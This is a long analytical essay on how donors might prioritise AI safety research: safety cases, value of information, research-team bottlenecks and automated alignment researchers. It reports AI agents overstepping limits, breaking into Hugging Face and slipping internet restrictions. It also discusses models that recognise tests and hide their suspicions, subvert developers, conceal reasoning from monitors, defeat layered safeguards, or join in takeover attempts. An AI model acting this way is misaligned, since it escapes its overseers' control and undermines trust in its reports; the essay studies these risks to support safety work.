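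Whether a premise is necessary also depends on the outcome. In the proposed debate method, a question whose answer would change with small errors gets no answer. So the agent can be safe without the missing evidence on small errors, but it may not be useful, and a company that wants an agent worth deploying still has to solve the problem.

The sketch's main weakness for choosing between grants is that it treats its claims as simply true or false. Buhl and colleagues say that a real case should give them probabilities. Without probabilities or costs, a funder can see what is missing but not which gap would be best to close. The AI company Anthropic, which has written its own sketches, says that a full safety case would ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe and could run to hundreds of pages.

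### From sketches to training runs

The assumption that isolation holds has since become very important. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

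According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the release or use of models. They recommend tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested and stopping a run if this passes a set threshold, as well as live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. Both recommendations raise research questions. The threshold is only as reliable as the measurement behind it, and a model that can hide its suspicions would stay below the threshold. The guidelines therefore give a reason to fund better ways of measuring whether models recognise tests, which might otherwise look like a minor technical topic.

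By November OpenAI was handing some of these questions to outsiders. It signed agreements with four groups, including Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
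- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claim about detection supports two of the others. If a model can plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning, clean test results and a clean record of internal use are both weaker evidence. Detection is therefore a good candidate for the bottleneck in this argument, which is a reason to spend more of the four months on it than on collecting more clean results.

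*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the way AI researchers have borrowed safety cases. In aviation and similar industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. In AI alignment, researchers have mostly used them to justify a finished system at release. If the argument has a gap at that stage, the company can do little except release the model anyway or hold it back. OpenAI's guidelines move the argument earlier, into training. A sketch for a system that nobody has built yet, like the debate one, comes earlier still, so researchers have time to work on what is missing.

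### Missing steps

A chain can leave out a step. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI's guidelines but worried that they rely on listing risks. thezvi also doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A capable agent may find a way around the safeguards that nobody has listed.

Leaving out a step may not change which of two grants looks better. Suppose the deception test also needs approval from the companies' lawyers, with a chance of 0.5. The total falls from 0.036 to 0.018, but the engineers would still raise it by half and the experiments by a fifth, so the engineers remain the better choice. The omission matters more when the missing step is itself the best place to spend. If a small grant for legal advice could raise the chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.9, it would beat both of the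 grants the donor was considering. A missing alternative route can also change the ranking, as the regulator did.

People can deliberately search for missing steps. OpenAI's guidelines include "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why. At one point in their argument, Buhl and colleagues include the claim that there are no further problems, and say the evidence for it should be that enough people have tried to find some. Neither exercise can prove that a list is complete, but asking the people who would have to adopt a test takes little effort and will probably reveal that lawyers are involved.

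### Estimates that are wrong or move together

The four numbers in the example are guesses, but the choice between the two grants doesn't depend on most of them. The chances of finishing in time and of carrying over to later models multiply both options equally, so the donor could be badly wrong about either and still choose correctly. The donor does need to know how much each grant would improve the step it funds. Funding the engineers is the better choice as long as they raise adoption from 0.4 to more than 0.48. The other numbers matter when the donor compares the whole plan with a different one.

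Steps can also depend on one another. A deception test that works on today's models is more likely to work on later ones, so each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Without that assumption, the probability that the test works on later models might be 0.18 instead of 0.6, because most tests never work at all. Using 0.18 would count the risk of failure twice and cut the total from 0.036 to 0.011.

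Treating safeguards as independent when their failures are linked makes a system look safer than it is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, arranged so that if one fails, the others can still prevent or limit the harm. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three fail together once in a thousand times. But if half of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a model that has worked out how all three operate, they all fail together about 5% of the time, fifty times as often. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, and the best thing to fund may be research into what the layers have in common. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its containment, which might expose a shared weakness before it causes an accident.

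### Long chains

A plan with ten necessary steps, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of success, and with twenty steps the chance is about 1%. Some plans are that fragile. But a chain can also get longer just because someone described it in more detail, and then a small pessimistic error in every step compounds. Suppose the true chance of adoption is 0.4, and an analyst splits adoption into four steps that each have a chance of about 0.8. If they cautiously write down 0.7 for each, the estimate for adoption falls to 0.24, although nothing about the companies has changed.

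The same habit can make a danger look negligible. Someone who lists fifteen things that must all happen before an AI system escapes control will get a tiny probability almost regardless of how likely they think each one is, especially if they leave out other ways it could escape.

One remedy is to also estimate the whole step directly, for example from how many earlier safety tests companies took up, and to look for a mistake if the two estimates differ widely. Combining independent arguments also helps. Buhl and colleagues suggest supplementing the argument from debate with evidence from the agent's behaviour or internal workings, so that the safety case might still be decent even if each argument has flaws.

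### Near-sightedness and uncertain timelines

Chains that reach far into the future suffer from the near-sightedness that Cotton-Barratt had hoped to measure, and better arithmetic can't fix it. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said that work for long-term scenarios might turn out "completely confused because we weren't thinking of the right type of things". In that case, every box in the chain has an estimate, but the boxes describe a system or a company that will never exist.

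Waiting for evidence doesn't fully solve this. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that getting evidence about the danger from powerful AI usually requires building powerful AI, which increases the danger if there is one. It therefore argues for theoretical work as well, and sets out five conditions a model must meet to be useful for evaluating arguments that AI could cause extinction.

Uncertainty about timelines affects the step "finished in time". Suppose dangerous systems will arrive in either five years or thirty. A quick project has a 4% chance of preventing a disaster if they arrive in five years, and 2% if they arrive in thirty, because the systems may have changed by then. A theoretical project needs ten years, so it has no chance in the short case and a 10% chance in the long one. The theoretical project is the better choice if the donor puts the chance of thirty years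 above one in three. If the donor also thinks there is an even chance that the theory uses the wrong concepts, the project's chance of success in the long case falls to 5%, and it is the better choice only if the chance of thirty years is above 57%.

By late 2026 some well-informed people thought the short case was close. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano said that a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as the following year. Although a ten-year project looks hopeless on that timeline, Christiano's main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely.

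The two positions are compatible if the backup is an alternative route. Suppose there is a 60% chance that existing methods will be good enough. A backup with a 5% chance of working when they fail would then add two percentage points to the overall chance of success, more than the engineers added in the first example. This assumes that the backup is ready in time, and the short timeline hurts the backup most by making that less likely.

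Christiano also thinks developers should probably slow down now. A slowdown would give both the quick project and the theoretical one a better chance of finishing in time. If it raised that chance for the deception test from 0.5 to 0.7, the total would rise from 0.036 to 0.05, and every other unfinished method would benefit too. But a donor can't buy a slowdown at a known price, so comparing it with a grant for engineers would require a separate chain, starting with who would have to agree to the slowdown.

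## Choosing between a broad map and a narrow causal analysis

A donor with a few months to decide usually can't both map the whole field and trace several plans in detail. Which to do depends on the value of information, meaning how much we can expect a study to improve the decision. *Value of information* explains that this depends on how likely the study is to change the decision and how much better the new choice would be. If the donor would make the same grant whatever a study found, the study wouldn't improve the decision.

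Doing only research that could change a decision rules out more research than one might think. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* estimates how much it would be worth to a donor choosing between charities assessed by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to know exactly how cost-effective GiveDirectly is. GiveDirectly gives cash to poor households. The information was worth almost nothing unless the money at stake ran into the trillions, because it would hardly ever change the donor's choice.

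Accuracy matters too. In an example from *how should we prioritize cause prioritization*, one project has a 10% chance of saving a million lives and another saves 10,000. The risky project saves 100,000 lives on average, so a donor who knows nothing more should choose it. If a data scientist could tell for certain whether the risky project would work, the donor could switch to the other in the 90% of cases where it wouldn't. That would save 9,000 more lives on average, which is worth $27 million at about $3,000 a life.

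If the data scientist is wrong 5% of the time, the value falls to 3,600 lives, because the donor sometimes abandons a project that would have saved a million. Below about 92% accuracy, the advice is worth nothing, because even after a negative verdict the risky project would have more than a 1% chance of working, which is enough to keep funding it. Few studies of AI safety could reliably reach 92% accuracy, though the options there seldom have such unequal payoffs.

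Funders in other fields already reason this way. Minelli and Baio (2015) recommended this approach for ranking medical research projects in *Value of Information*. GiveWell directs about $10 million a year to new randomised trials (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025, *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder*). That money could go directly to health programmes, but a trial's result can redirect much larger sums later.

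### Ten areas and a limited number of weeks

Suppose one of ten research areas holds the bottleneck. A causal analysis of one area takes five weeks and shows for certain whether the bottleneck is there. A broad scan of all ten takes ten weeks and produces a shortlist of three. The shortlist includes the right area 80% of the time, and its other entries are random.

If all ten areas initially seem equally likely to be the bottleneck, a donor with 25 weeks has a 50% chance of finding it by doing five deep studies, and an 80% chance by doing the scan and then studying all three shortlisted areas. With only 15 weeks, the donor has a 30% chance by doing three deep studies, and a 27% chance by doing the scan, which leaves time for just one study.

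The last column of this table gives the accuracy at which the two plans would do equally well, where accuracy means how often the shortlist includes the right area.

| Weeks available | Deep studies only | Scan first | Accuracy the scan needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30% | 27% | 90% |
| 20 | 40% | 53% | 60% |
| 25 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 30 | 60% | 83% | 53% |
| 35 | 70% | 86% | 58% |
| 40 | 80% | 89% | 65% |
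| 45 | 100% | 91% | 100% |

The scan helps most when there is time to check the whole shortlist but not the whole field. With 45 weeks, the donor can study nine of the ten areas and assess the tenth by elimination, so the scan only wastes time.

A strong initial belief also makes the scan less useful. Suppose the donor is 60% sure that one area is the bottleneck and thinks the other nine are equally likely, at about 4.4% each. With 15 weeks, the donor can do three deep studies and find the bottleneck 69% of the time (60% plus twice 4.4%). Scanning first leaves time for only one deep study, which should go to the favourite whatever the result. Even if the favourite misses the shortlist, it still has a 28% chance of being the bottleneck, against 20% for each area that made the list. The donor therefore finds the bottleneck only 60% of the time. When there is time for only one study after the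 scan, the scan can't change the decision if the favourite starts above about 51%.

### What else favours breadth or depth

In the 15-week case, the better choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The figures above count only bottlenecks that a deep study has confirmed. If the donor will also fund a best guess when the studies find nothing, they pick the right area 40% of the time with three deep studies and 53% of the time with a scan and one study. Scanning first is then better as long as the harm from funding the wrong area is less than half the benefit of funding the right one. A donor paying for a small pilot can accept that risk, but a funder about to build an institute probably shouldn't.

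A scan also needs a good taxonomy, because it may not be accurate enough if it puts half of the relevant work under the wrong heading. Deep studies also start from a list of areas, but researchers then trace causes beyond any one area. For example, if all ten areas are short of supervisors, the bottleneck is supervision rather than any one area, and a deep study of almost any of them could reveal the shortage.

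Deep studies are never conclusive, especially about distant outcomes, which are the hardest to foresee. But if each one missed a fifth of the bottlenecks it should have found, both plans' 25-week figures would fall by the same share, from 50% to 40% and from 80% to 64%, because both plans end in deep studies.

Sharing work strengthens the case for scanning first. Two donors with 15 weeks each who are looking for the same bottleneck can find it 83% of the time if they pool their time and scan first, compared with 60% if they pool it for deep studies alone. Using a published shortlist takes a donor almost no time. If the donor has 15 weeks to check its three entries, the shortlist is worth using when it includes the right area more than 30% of the time, which is how often three random areas would. The donor still has to make sure that the shortlist fits their question. The 2025 expert survey,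 for instance, left out governance.

When many donors rely on one analysis, though, they also share its mistakes. After Rethink Priorities launched its cross-cause fund, a reader worried that half of the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that nobody had a special interest in global health. The reader relied on an AI model's ranking of the team's interests, which is weak evidence of bias, but a fund that many donors trust still has good reason to recruit critics with other backgrounds.

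Neuroscientists have studied a similar trade-off. *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* gives the example of choosing an online food supplier after moving house. Someone who glances at many shops can't tell which is best, but examining only a few closely may mean missing a much better one. According to *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, it is best to look at many options when capacity to investigate is low and to concentrate on relatively few as it grows. People come close to this in experiments.

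The ten-area example, where a donor with little time should skip the scan, seems to contradict this because its scan takes ten weeks to produce anything. In the experiments, people can spread even a small budget over many options. If the scan took five weeks, scanning first would do better with 15 weeks available, by 53% to 30%. A donor in a hurry should therefore look for a quicker scan, such as a few days of phone calls, before giving up on breadth.

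The same research recommends depth when most options are good and breadth when few are. The ten-area example is an extreme case of having few good options, since only one area is right. If six of the ten were worth funding, deep studies of three areas chosen at random would find at least one of the six 97% of the time, and a broad map would be of little use.

Two papers also give some guidance on how many options to consider. *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) found that someone with little capacity should sample exactly five options, and that when capacity is large, the best number grows more slowly than capacity. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (2021) studied decisions that branch into further decisions and found that, with plenty of capacity, the best plan was often to follow just two branches from each point. This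 suggests considering two possible causes at each step of a causal analysis, rather than listing every cause or settling on the first. It is only an analogy, because the models assume much simpler payoffs than those of AI safety research.

### How much research goes to each kind of comparison

In 2025 Rethink Priorities opened its series *Doing Prioritization Better* by asking whether effective altruists divide their research sensibly. It distinguished three kinds of comparison and estimated how many full-time staff ten organisations devoted to each. The examples from AI safety are equivalents of these comparisons within that field.

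| Kind of work | What it compares | Equivalent within AI safety | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause prioritisation | Whole causes | Technical research against governance | 19.5 | 9% |
| Within-cause prioritisation | Projects in one cause | Two grants for evaluations | 198.1 | 89% |
| Cross-cause prioritisation | Projects in different causes | A grant for evaluations against one for governance | 4.0 | 2% |

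The counts are rough. All 32 staff attributed to the Centre for the Governance of AI count as within-cause prioritisers, although much of their work presumably doesn't rank anything. Leaving them out lowers the within-cause share only from 89% to 88%. The cause prioritisation share is less reliable, because about four-fifths of it comes from the Global Priorities Institute, which mostly studied foundational questions and rarely compared causes by name. Without the institute, that share falls from 9% to about 2%.

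Rethink Priorities concluded that the movement "may well be radically misallocating its prioritization efforts". The gap in staff numbers isn't enough to show this, because the next researcher might still achieve more in the crowded category, where data are better and specialists can catch one another's mistakes. Rethink Priorities acknowledged these strengths in the series and proposed measuring the value of information from each kind of work, which would be a better basis for moving researchers.

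Its list of conditions is more useful to a donor. Comparing whole causes works well if causes differ a lot in how much good they do per dollar and the projects within each cause are similar. If projects differ more than causes do, donors should compare projects directly. For example, suppose the projects in one area of AI safety achieve between 5 and 7 units of good per million dollars, with an average of 6, and those in another achieve between 0 and 12, with an average of 4. A donor using a map of averages would choose the first area, where the best project achieves 7, even though the best project in the second achieves 12.

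A commenter objected that the split depends on how people define causes. Comparing farmed with wild animals is within-cause work if animal welfare is one cause, but cause prioritisation if the two are separate causes. Rethink Priorities pointed out that rankings made within separate causes are often hard to combine because the studies use different units or standards of evidence. A funder in AI safety could have the same trouble combining a study that counts useful papers with one that estimates how much a policy reduces risk. The commenter agreed and suggested that this was a reason to make comparisons overlap, so that if one study finds that A beats B and another finds that B beats C, a funder can conclude that A beats C.

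Another reader argued that comparisons between causes are far more uncertain than comparisons within one, because doubts shared by two projects in the same cause cancel out when a donor compares them. For example, a donor choosing between two campaigns for chickens doesn't need to know how much a chicken's suffering matters. This is a strong argument for narrow comparisons, but the reader went too far in suggesting that the arrival date of human-level AI often wouldn't affect a choice between two AI projects. The choice between a quick project and a theoretical one that needs ten years depends on that date. Rethink Priorities replied that concentrating on one cause doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how it compares with others, and means giving up the research that could.

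Within-cause research may dominate largely because existing organisations can do it more easily. A reader with an operations background suggested this explanation, and Rethink Priorities agreed. Specialists in each cause have networks and institutions, but few organisations have a mandate to compare causes. In AI safety, a team of evaluations specialists can rank evaluations grants but may have nobody able to judge whether the money would do more in governance.

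### Scanning, tracing and revising the map

Donors can switch between deep studies and a broad scan. The donor who is 60% sure of one area and has 25 weeks should study that area first, with a 60% chance of being able to stop after five weeks. Otherwise, they still have time for the scan and two more deep studies. This plan finds the bottleneck 84% of the time, compared with 78% for five deep studies. Scanning first also finds it 84% of the time, but takes at least 15 weeks to give an answer.

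A donor with no favourite area should scan them all, choose a shortlist and trace those areas one at a time, revising the map after each study. With the earlier numbers, each area on the shortlist has a 27% chance of being right and each of the others about 3%. If the first study finds nothing, the other two on the shortlist rise to 36% each. If all three studies find nothing, the remaining seven areas have a 14% chance each, and the donor should ask why the scan failed before trusting it for anything else.

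The deep studies can also improve the map in ways a scan can't. Suppose the team studying one area finds that everyone there is waiting for access to unreleased models. The donor should check whether other areas are waiting too, since one agreement with a company might help them all. The map then needs a column for access, and an area that looked neglected may be blocked by a lack of it.

The value of studying an area depends on how much the donor's opinion of it could change, so choosing the shortlist by average scores is a mistake. Suppose a grant in area X would certainly achieve 5 units of good, while a grant in area Y has a 70% chance of achieving 2 and a 30% chance of achieving 12. Both average 5. Studying X wouldn't change the donor's choice, but studying Y would let them fund Y if it would achieve 12 and X otherwise, for an average of 7.1. Areas where experts disagree sharply are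 therefore often better candidates for a deep study than areas that everyone rates as fairly good.

### When to stop studying and fund something

How much to spend on such research depends on the size of the budget it might redirect. Suppose a donor has a budget m and a study costs c, with a probability p of finding a grant n times as good as the present best. The study pays for itself if

(m − c) × [1 + p(n − 1)] > m, or p(n − 1) > c / (m − c)

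To pay for itself, a $200,000 study for a donor with $10 million has to improve the expected result by only about 2%. A 20% chance of finding a grant that is 11% better is enough. The case for research is stronger if the best options are far better than the rest, as Christiano argued in an essay that *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* summarises. A 1 in 400 chance of finding something ten times as good would justify the study.

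Smaller budgets justify less analysis of how to spend them. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that Rethink Priorities' new fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round. Improving that allocation by 10% would be worth about $70,000, which wouldn't pay for much of a research team. The team's work has to influence later rounds or other donors to be worth its cost.

The formula also leaves out delay, which matters a lot when events move fast. If waiting for the $200,000 study makes every grant 20% less useful, the study has to improve the expected result by about 28% to break even, instead of 2%. If it has a 20% chance of finding a better grant, that grant has to be about 2.4 times as good as the old one.

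Delay can reverse the result in the ten-area example too. Suppose fixing the bottleneck loses 4% of its original value each week, and the donor has 25 weeks and thinks every area is equally likely to be the bottleneck. Doing up to five deep studies, and stopping as soon as one succeeds, captures 20% of the original value on average. Scanning first captures 16%, because all its answers come late. If one area instead starts with a 60% chance of being the bottleneck, and a wrong grant costs little, the donor should fund that area immediately. The expected value is 60% of the original, compared with about 53% if the donor studies the area first.

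Other critics doubt that more research would settle the biggest comparisons. Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, argues that most conclusions about the best cause rest on philosophical evidence too weak to justify confidence. Davis runs Rethink Priorities, so this criticism comes from within the field. *cause plurality vs cause prioritization* considers a robust consensus on a single top cause almost impossible to reach, and favours supporting several. These arguments have less force within AI safety, where a donor can find out how many people a supervisor guides without resolving any ethical question. They still apply to choices such as whether to prevent misuse now or prepare for systems that don't exist yet.

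*Doing Prioritization Better* recommends shallow investigations of many causes when technology is changing rapidly, because a detailed ranking may be out of date before anyone uses it. One reader complained that the movement had been slow to respond to new technology and politics. Rethink Priorities answered that the movement could also do damage by moving people and money to a new idea before checking it. A funder can limit both risks by changing small grants quickly and large commitments slowly.

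Small grants can also replace some of the research. One suggestion for young research areas is to make around fifteen grants of $5,000 to $15,000 and see what happens, instead of starting with a conventional cost-effectiveness analysis. This would cost at most $225,000, about as much as the study in the example above, and some of the work might be useful in itself. The donor can learn within months whether a group can recruit people and finish an experiment, but would still have to investigate separately whether AI companies will adopt the result.

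## Interviewing employers, and what automation does to the shortage

In early 2024 and again in late 2025, MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, asked the people who run AI safety groups what their groups lack. These interviews give the clearest account so far of why a field with money and plenty of applicants can still struggle to grow.

### The 2025 interviews

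MATS Research held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last three months of 2025. It used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. John Teichman conducted every interview and wrote the report, which he calls a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, so the findings on governance draw on fewer interviews.

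The main finding was that technical organisations, even those with money, have too few senior people who can supervise others, as in the earlier example of 100 juniors and 15 supervisors.

The shortage changes how organisations hire. If nobody has time to train a new researcher, a group can hire only people who need little training, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction. A bad hire also does more harm, because that person takes up a supervisor's time that nobody can replace. Employers therefore want reliable evidence about candidates. They told Teichman that the best evidence was having worked with the candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, and they gave this more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. References from professors counted for little, because professors describe all their students as brilliant.

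An invented example shows how this affects applicants. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 10 of them could do it with little supervision. Ordinary interviews pass 80% of those 10 but also 20% of the other 90, so only 8 of the 26 people who pass are suitable. A trusted colleague would recommend 80% of the suitable people they had worked with and only 2% of the rest, but just 30 of the applicants, including 3 of the suitable ones, have worked with such a colleague. An employer who relies on recommendations will choose a suitable person about 82% of the time, compared with 31% for interviews, but will never consider the other 7 suitable people. The employer will then sincerely report that good applicants are rare.

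Some of the remedies interviewees suggested would help employers find more of these people. If mentors on training programmes filled in a standard evaluation of each trainee's research taste, speed, communication and independence, employers could compare people they had never met. Some organisations wanted four-week work trials, which would find people who fit a team. They thought these would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as the usual three-month fellowship. Others wanted longer trials to find people who can work without a supervisor, the quality in shortest supply, because three months is often too short to tell them from people who do well only under close supervision.

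Some large organisations had people free to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal rules on staff numbers, so a grant to train supervisors would not help them hire.

AI companies are also short of implementation staff, which affects whether they adopt safety research. These staff take ideas that researchers have tested and build them into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The work requires years of software experience, and companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineers, so training programmes for researchers do little to ease the shortage. In governance, the scarce skill was knowing how government works from the inside, and interviewees thought placements in congressional offices or agencies taught it better than separate policy projects.

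### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The earlier edition came out in May 2024. yams, Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews lasting 30 minutes to two hours, at first to investigate the common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders. They found the claim partly true, mostly at medium-sized organisations. They also sorted researchers into three types that the field still uses.

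| Type | Main strength | How people become one |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly and learns from each result | By doing many experiments, often after engineering or academic work elsewhere |
| Connector | Links theory to experiments and starts new lines of research | Through years of reading and argument with other researchers |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects and explains the work to others | Mostly through ordinary jobs, followed by some time learning the field |

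Safety teams at AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff also wanted experienced Iterators most. Most of these small organisations had grown up around one Connector's ideas and had little use for a second Connector. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. Funders of independent researchers thought there were plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more of them to work on existing research directions.

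These categories hide differences between teams. A commenter who seems to work on Anthropic's interpretability team pointed out that the team had called managers its most important hire in April 2024. One of the writers replied that a manager lets a team add 5 to 10 Iterators and accounts for about half of the team's output, and so is worth 2.5 to 5 employees.

The writer accepted that the estimate holds only if the organisation can find those Iterators once it has the manager. A donor should check this before paying for a manager.

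By late 2025, organisations still wanted Iterators most, but a majority of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. The shortage of supervisors is also much more prominent than in the 2024 edition. The field may have changed, but MATS may also have interviewed different people, and neither edition reports how many interviewees held each view.

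### What employers can't see

Interviewing employers is a good way to find out what stops existing organisations from growing, but a much worse way to find work that no organisation does yet. One reader of the 2024 edition said that asking current organisations how many Connectors they need was like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A group built around one person's research agenda has no job for someone with a different agenda, even if that person could start a valuable new group. In reply, yams and colleagues said they had deliberately written little about what founding new organisations would require.

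Neither edition reports interviews with rejected applicants or with people who never found a funder for their projects. If funders leave good proposals unread because they have too few grantmakers, the people waiting for an answer will know more about it than employers do. In the example above, an employer's account would never include the seven suitable applicants nobody could vouch for.

MATS also has an interest in the results, because it trains researchers. Its 2025 report concludes that fellowships like its own play a crucial role in hiring and ends with a request for donations, which is a reason to be careful with its recommendations. The main finding is less convenient for MATS, since a field that can't supervise its juniors might not need a programme that trains more of them.

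Other reports of the shortage are less independent than they look. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* called research management a substantial bottleneck because it requires familiarity with safety research, skill with people and management experience. The article drew on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and helped guide both sets of interviews. 80,000 Hours had heard similar things from other leaders, which is some confirmation, but a donor shouldn't count the article and the MATS report as two separate studies.

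Nobody has checked how well the 2024 edition predicted later hiring. When a reader asked about this, someone replying for the 2025 report said that the three types had held up and that past predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change". The 2024 edition would be hard to score because its interviewees disagreed about future needs. The 2025 edition is easier to score. Its interviewees expected organisations to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and anyone can count job adverts now and compare the numbers in 2027.

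A donor can learn more from a few interviews by asking employers what happened instead of what they need. "We need senior researchers" is an opinion, but an employer can also report facts, such as how many people each supervisor guides, why the group turned down its last three candidates, and what it did with its last unexpected donation. The donor should then ask some of the candidates similar questions.

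### Whether the field trains the wrong people

A competing view is that the field trains too many researchers and too few people to manage, found and run organisations. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* lists programme managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff, organisation leaders and founders among the scarce roles. There can be a shortage even when many people apply. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, some jobs attract hundreds of applicants but only a few meet employers' needs, and those few tend to get several offers. The second-best candidate is often much weaker than the best, so an organisation that loses its first choice may hire nobody.

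Kidd agrees with much of this. He told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the easiest gains in field-building, and he argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers and prolific writers too much status compared with founders. He admits that he has little evidence for many of his claims, and that heading such an organisation gives him a conflict of interest.

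His critics doubted that more founders would help. One researcher thought founders have to make difficult judgements without mentors or clear feedback, so most people should get experience in the field first. Another commenter asked whether Apollo Research had anyone highly experienced when it began. Others worried that new founders would start a fifth evaluations company rather than do something new. Programmes to bring people into the field can also lead them to the wrong work. Someone who had helped run recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that their clearest effect on any participant was to send that person to OpenAI to make AI more capable.

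MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd said that participants' technical ability had risen, citing mentors' ratings, coding tests and the jobs people got afterwards. One critic thought the typical participant had got worse and claimed that half could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. A participant in both the fourth and eighth rounds thought quality had fallen slightly, but said that the fourth had more very weak people and that most people in the eighth were seriously concerned about the danger. All of them could be right, since participants may have become better engineers who have thought less about the problem. A low acceptance rate doesn't show whether the programme selects for engineering ability or for having thought about the problem.

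MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for its winter 2026 programme, which seems odd if the field is so short of supervision. Perhaps many of the applicants weren't good enough, or their research looked unpromising, in which case the field is short of good supervisors rather than willing ones. But if MATS lacked the money or space for them, a donor could ease the shortage quite quickly.

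The two diagnoses overlap, because a research manager is both a kind of supervisor and an Amplifier. The remedy depends on which part of supervision takes up senior researchers' time. Suppose a supervisor has ten hours a week for four juniors, or 2.5 hours each. If planning, reporting and personnel matters take up an hour of that, a manager could take them over, and the supervisor could give six juniors 1.5 hours of research guidance each. If those matters take only 15 minutes, handing them over would still leave the supervisor with time for only four. In the first case, the field can recruit managers from outside, which yams and colleagues found that organisations often did successfully. In the second, it needs more people with research taste, who take years to train.

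### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Automation could relieve the shortage if AI systems took over the work of juniors or supervisors. Teichman's interviewees mainly expected AI to take over junior work. They said that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors did, because seniors noticed when code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. If they are right, automation makes taste and checking more valuable. But the interviewees were experienced people judging the value of experience, so the claim needs better evidence.

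In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents could do alignment research that has a clear measure of success. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, ten known faults to correct in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Chen and Kirchner were affiliated with Anthropic.

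For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result where the other agents could read it. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

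share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark, for example, it has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't win by exploiting a single test. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

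On all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the fault in nearly all automated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of those faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities. For the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours. An agent cost about $4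 an hour to run, not counting training hardware, while the researchers were paid $150.

The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't see a score and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through ordinary random noise, the highest would typically be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Luck probably exaggerates the agents' lead over the humans, though it can't explain the improvement on the unseen benchmarks.

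Chen and colleagues' strongest challenge to the employers' view comes from comparing 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need a researcher with good taste to point them towards a method. But they did rely on earlier researchers. Every run began with a survey of published work, and 98% of the methods for the fault of agreeing with users built on one existing approach. When the survey was removed in a single test, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

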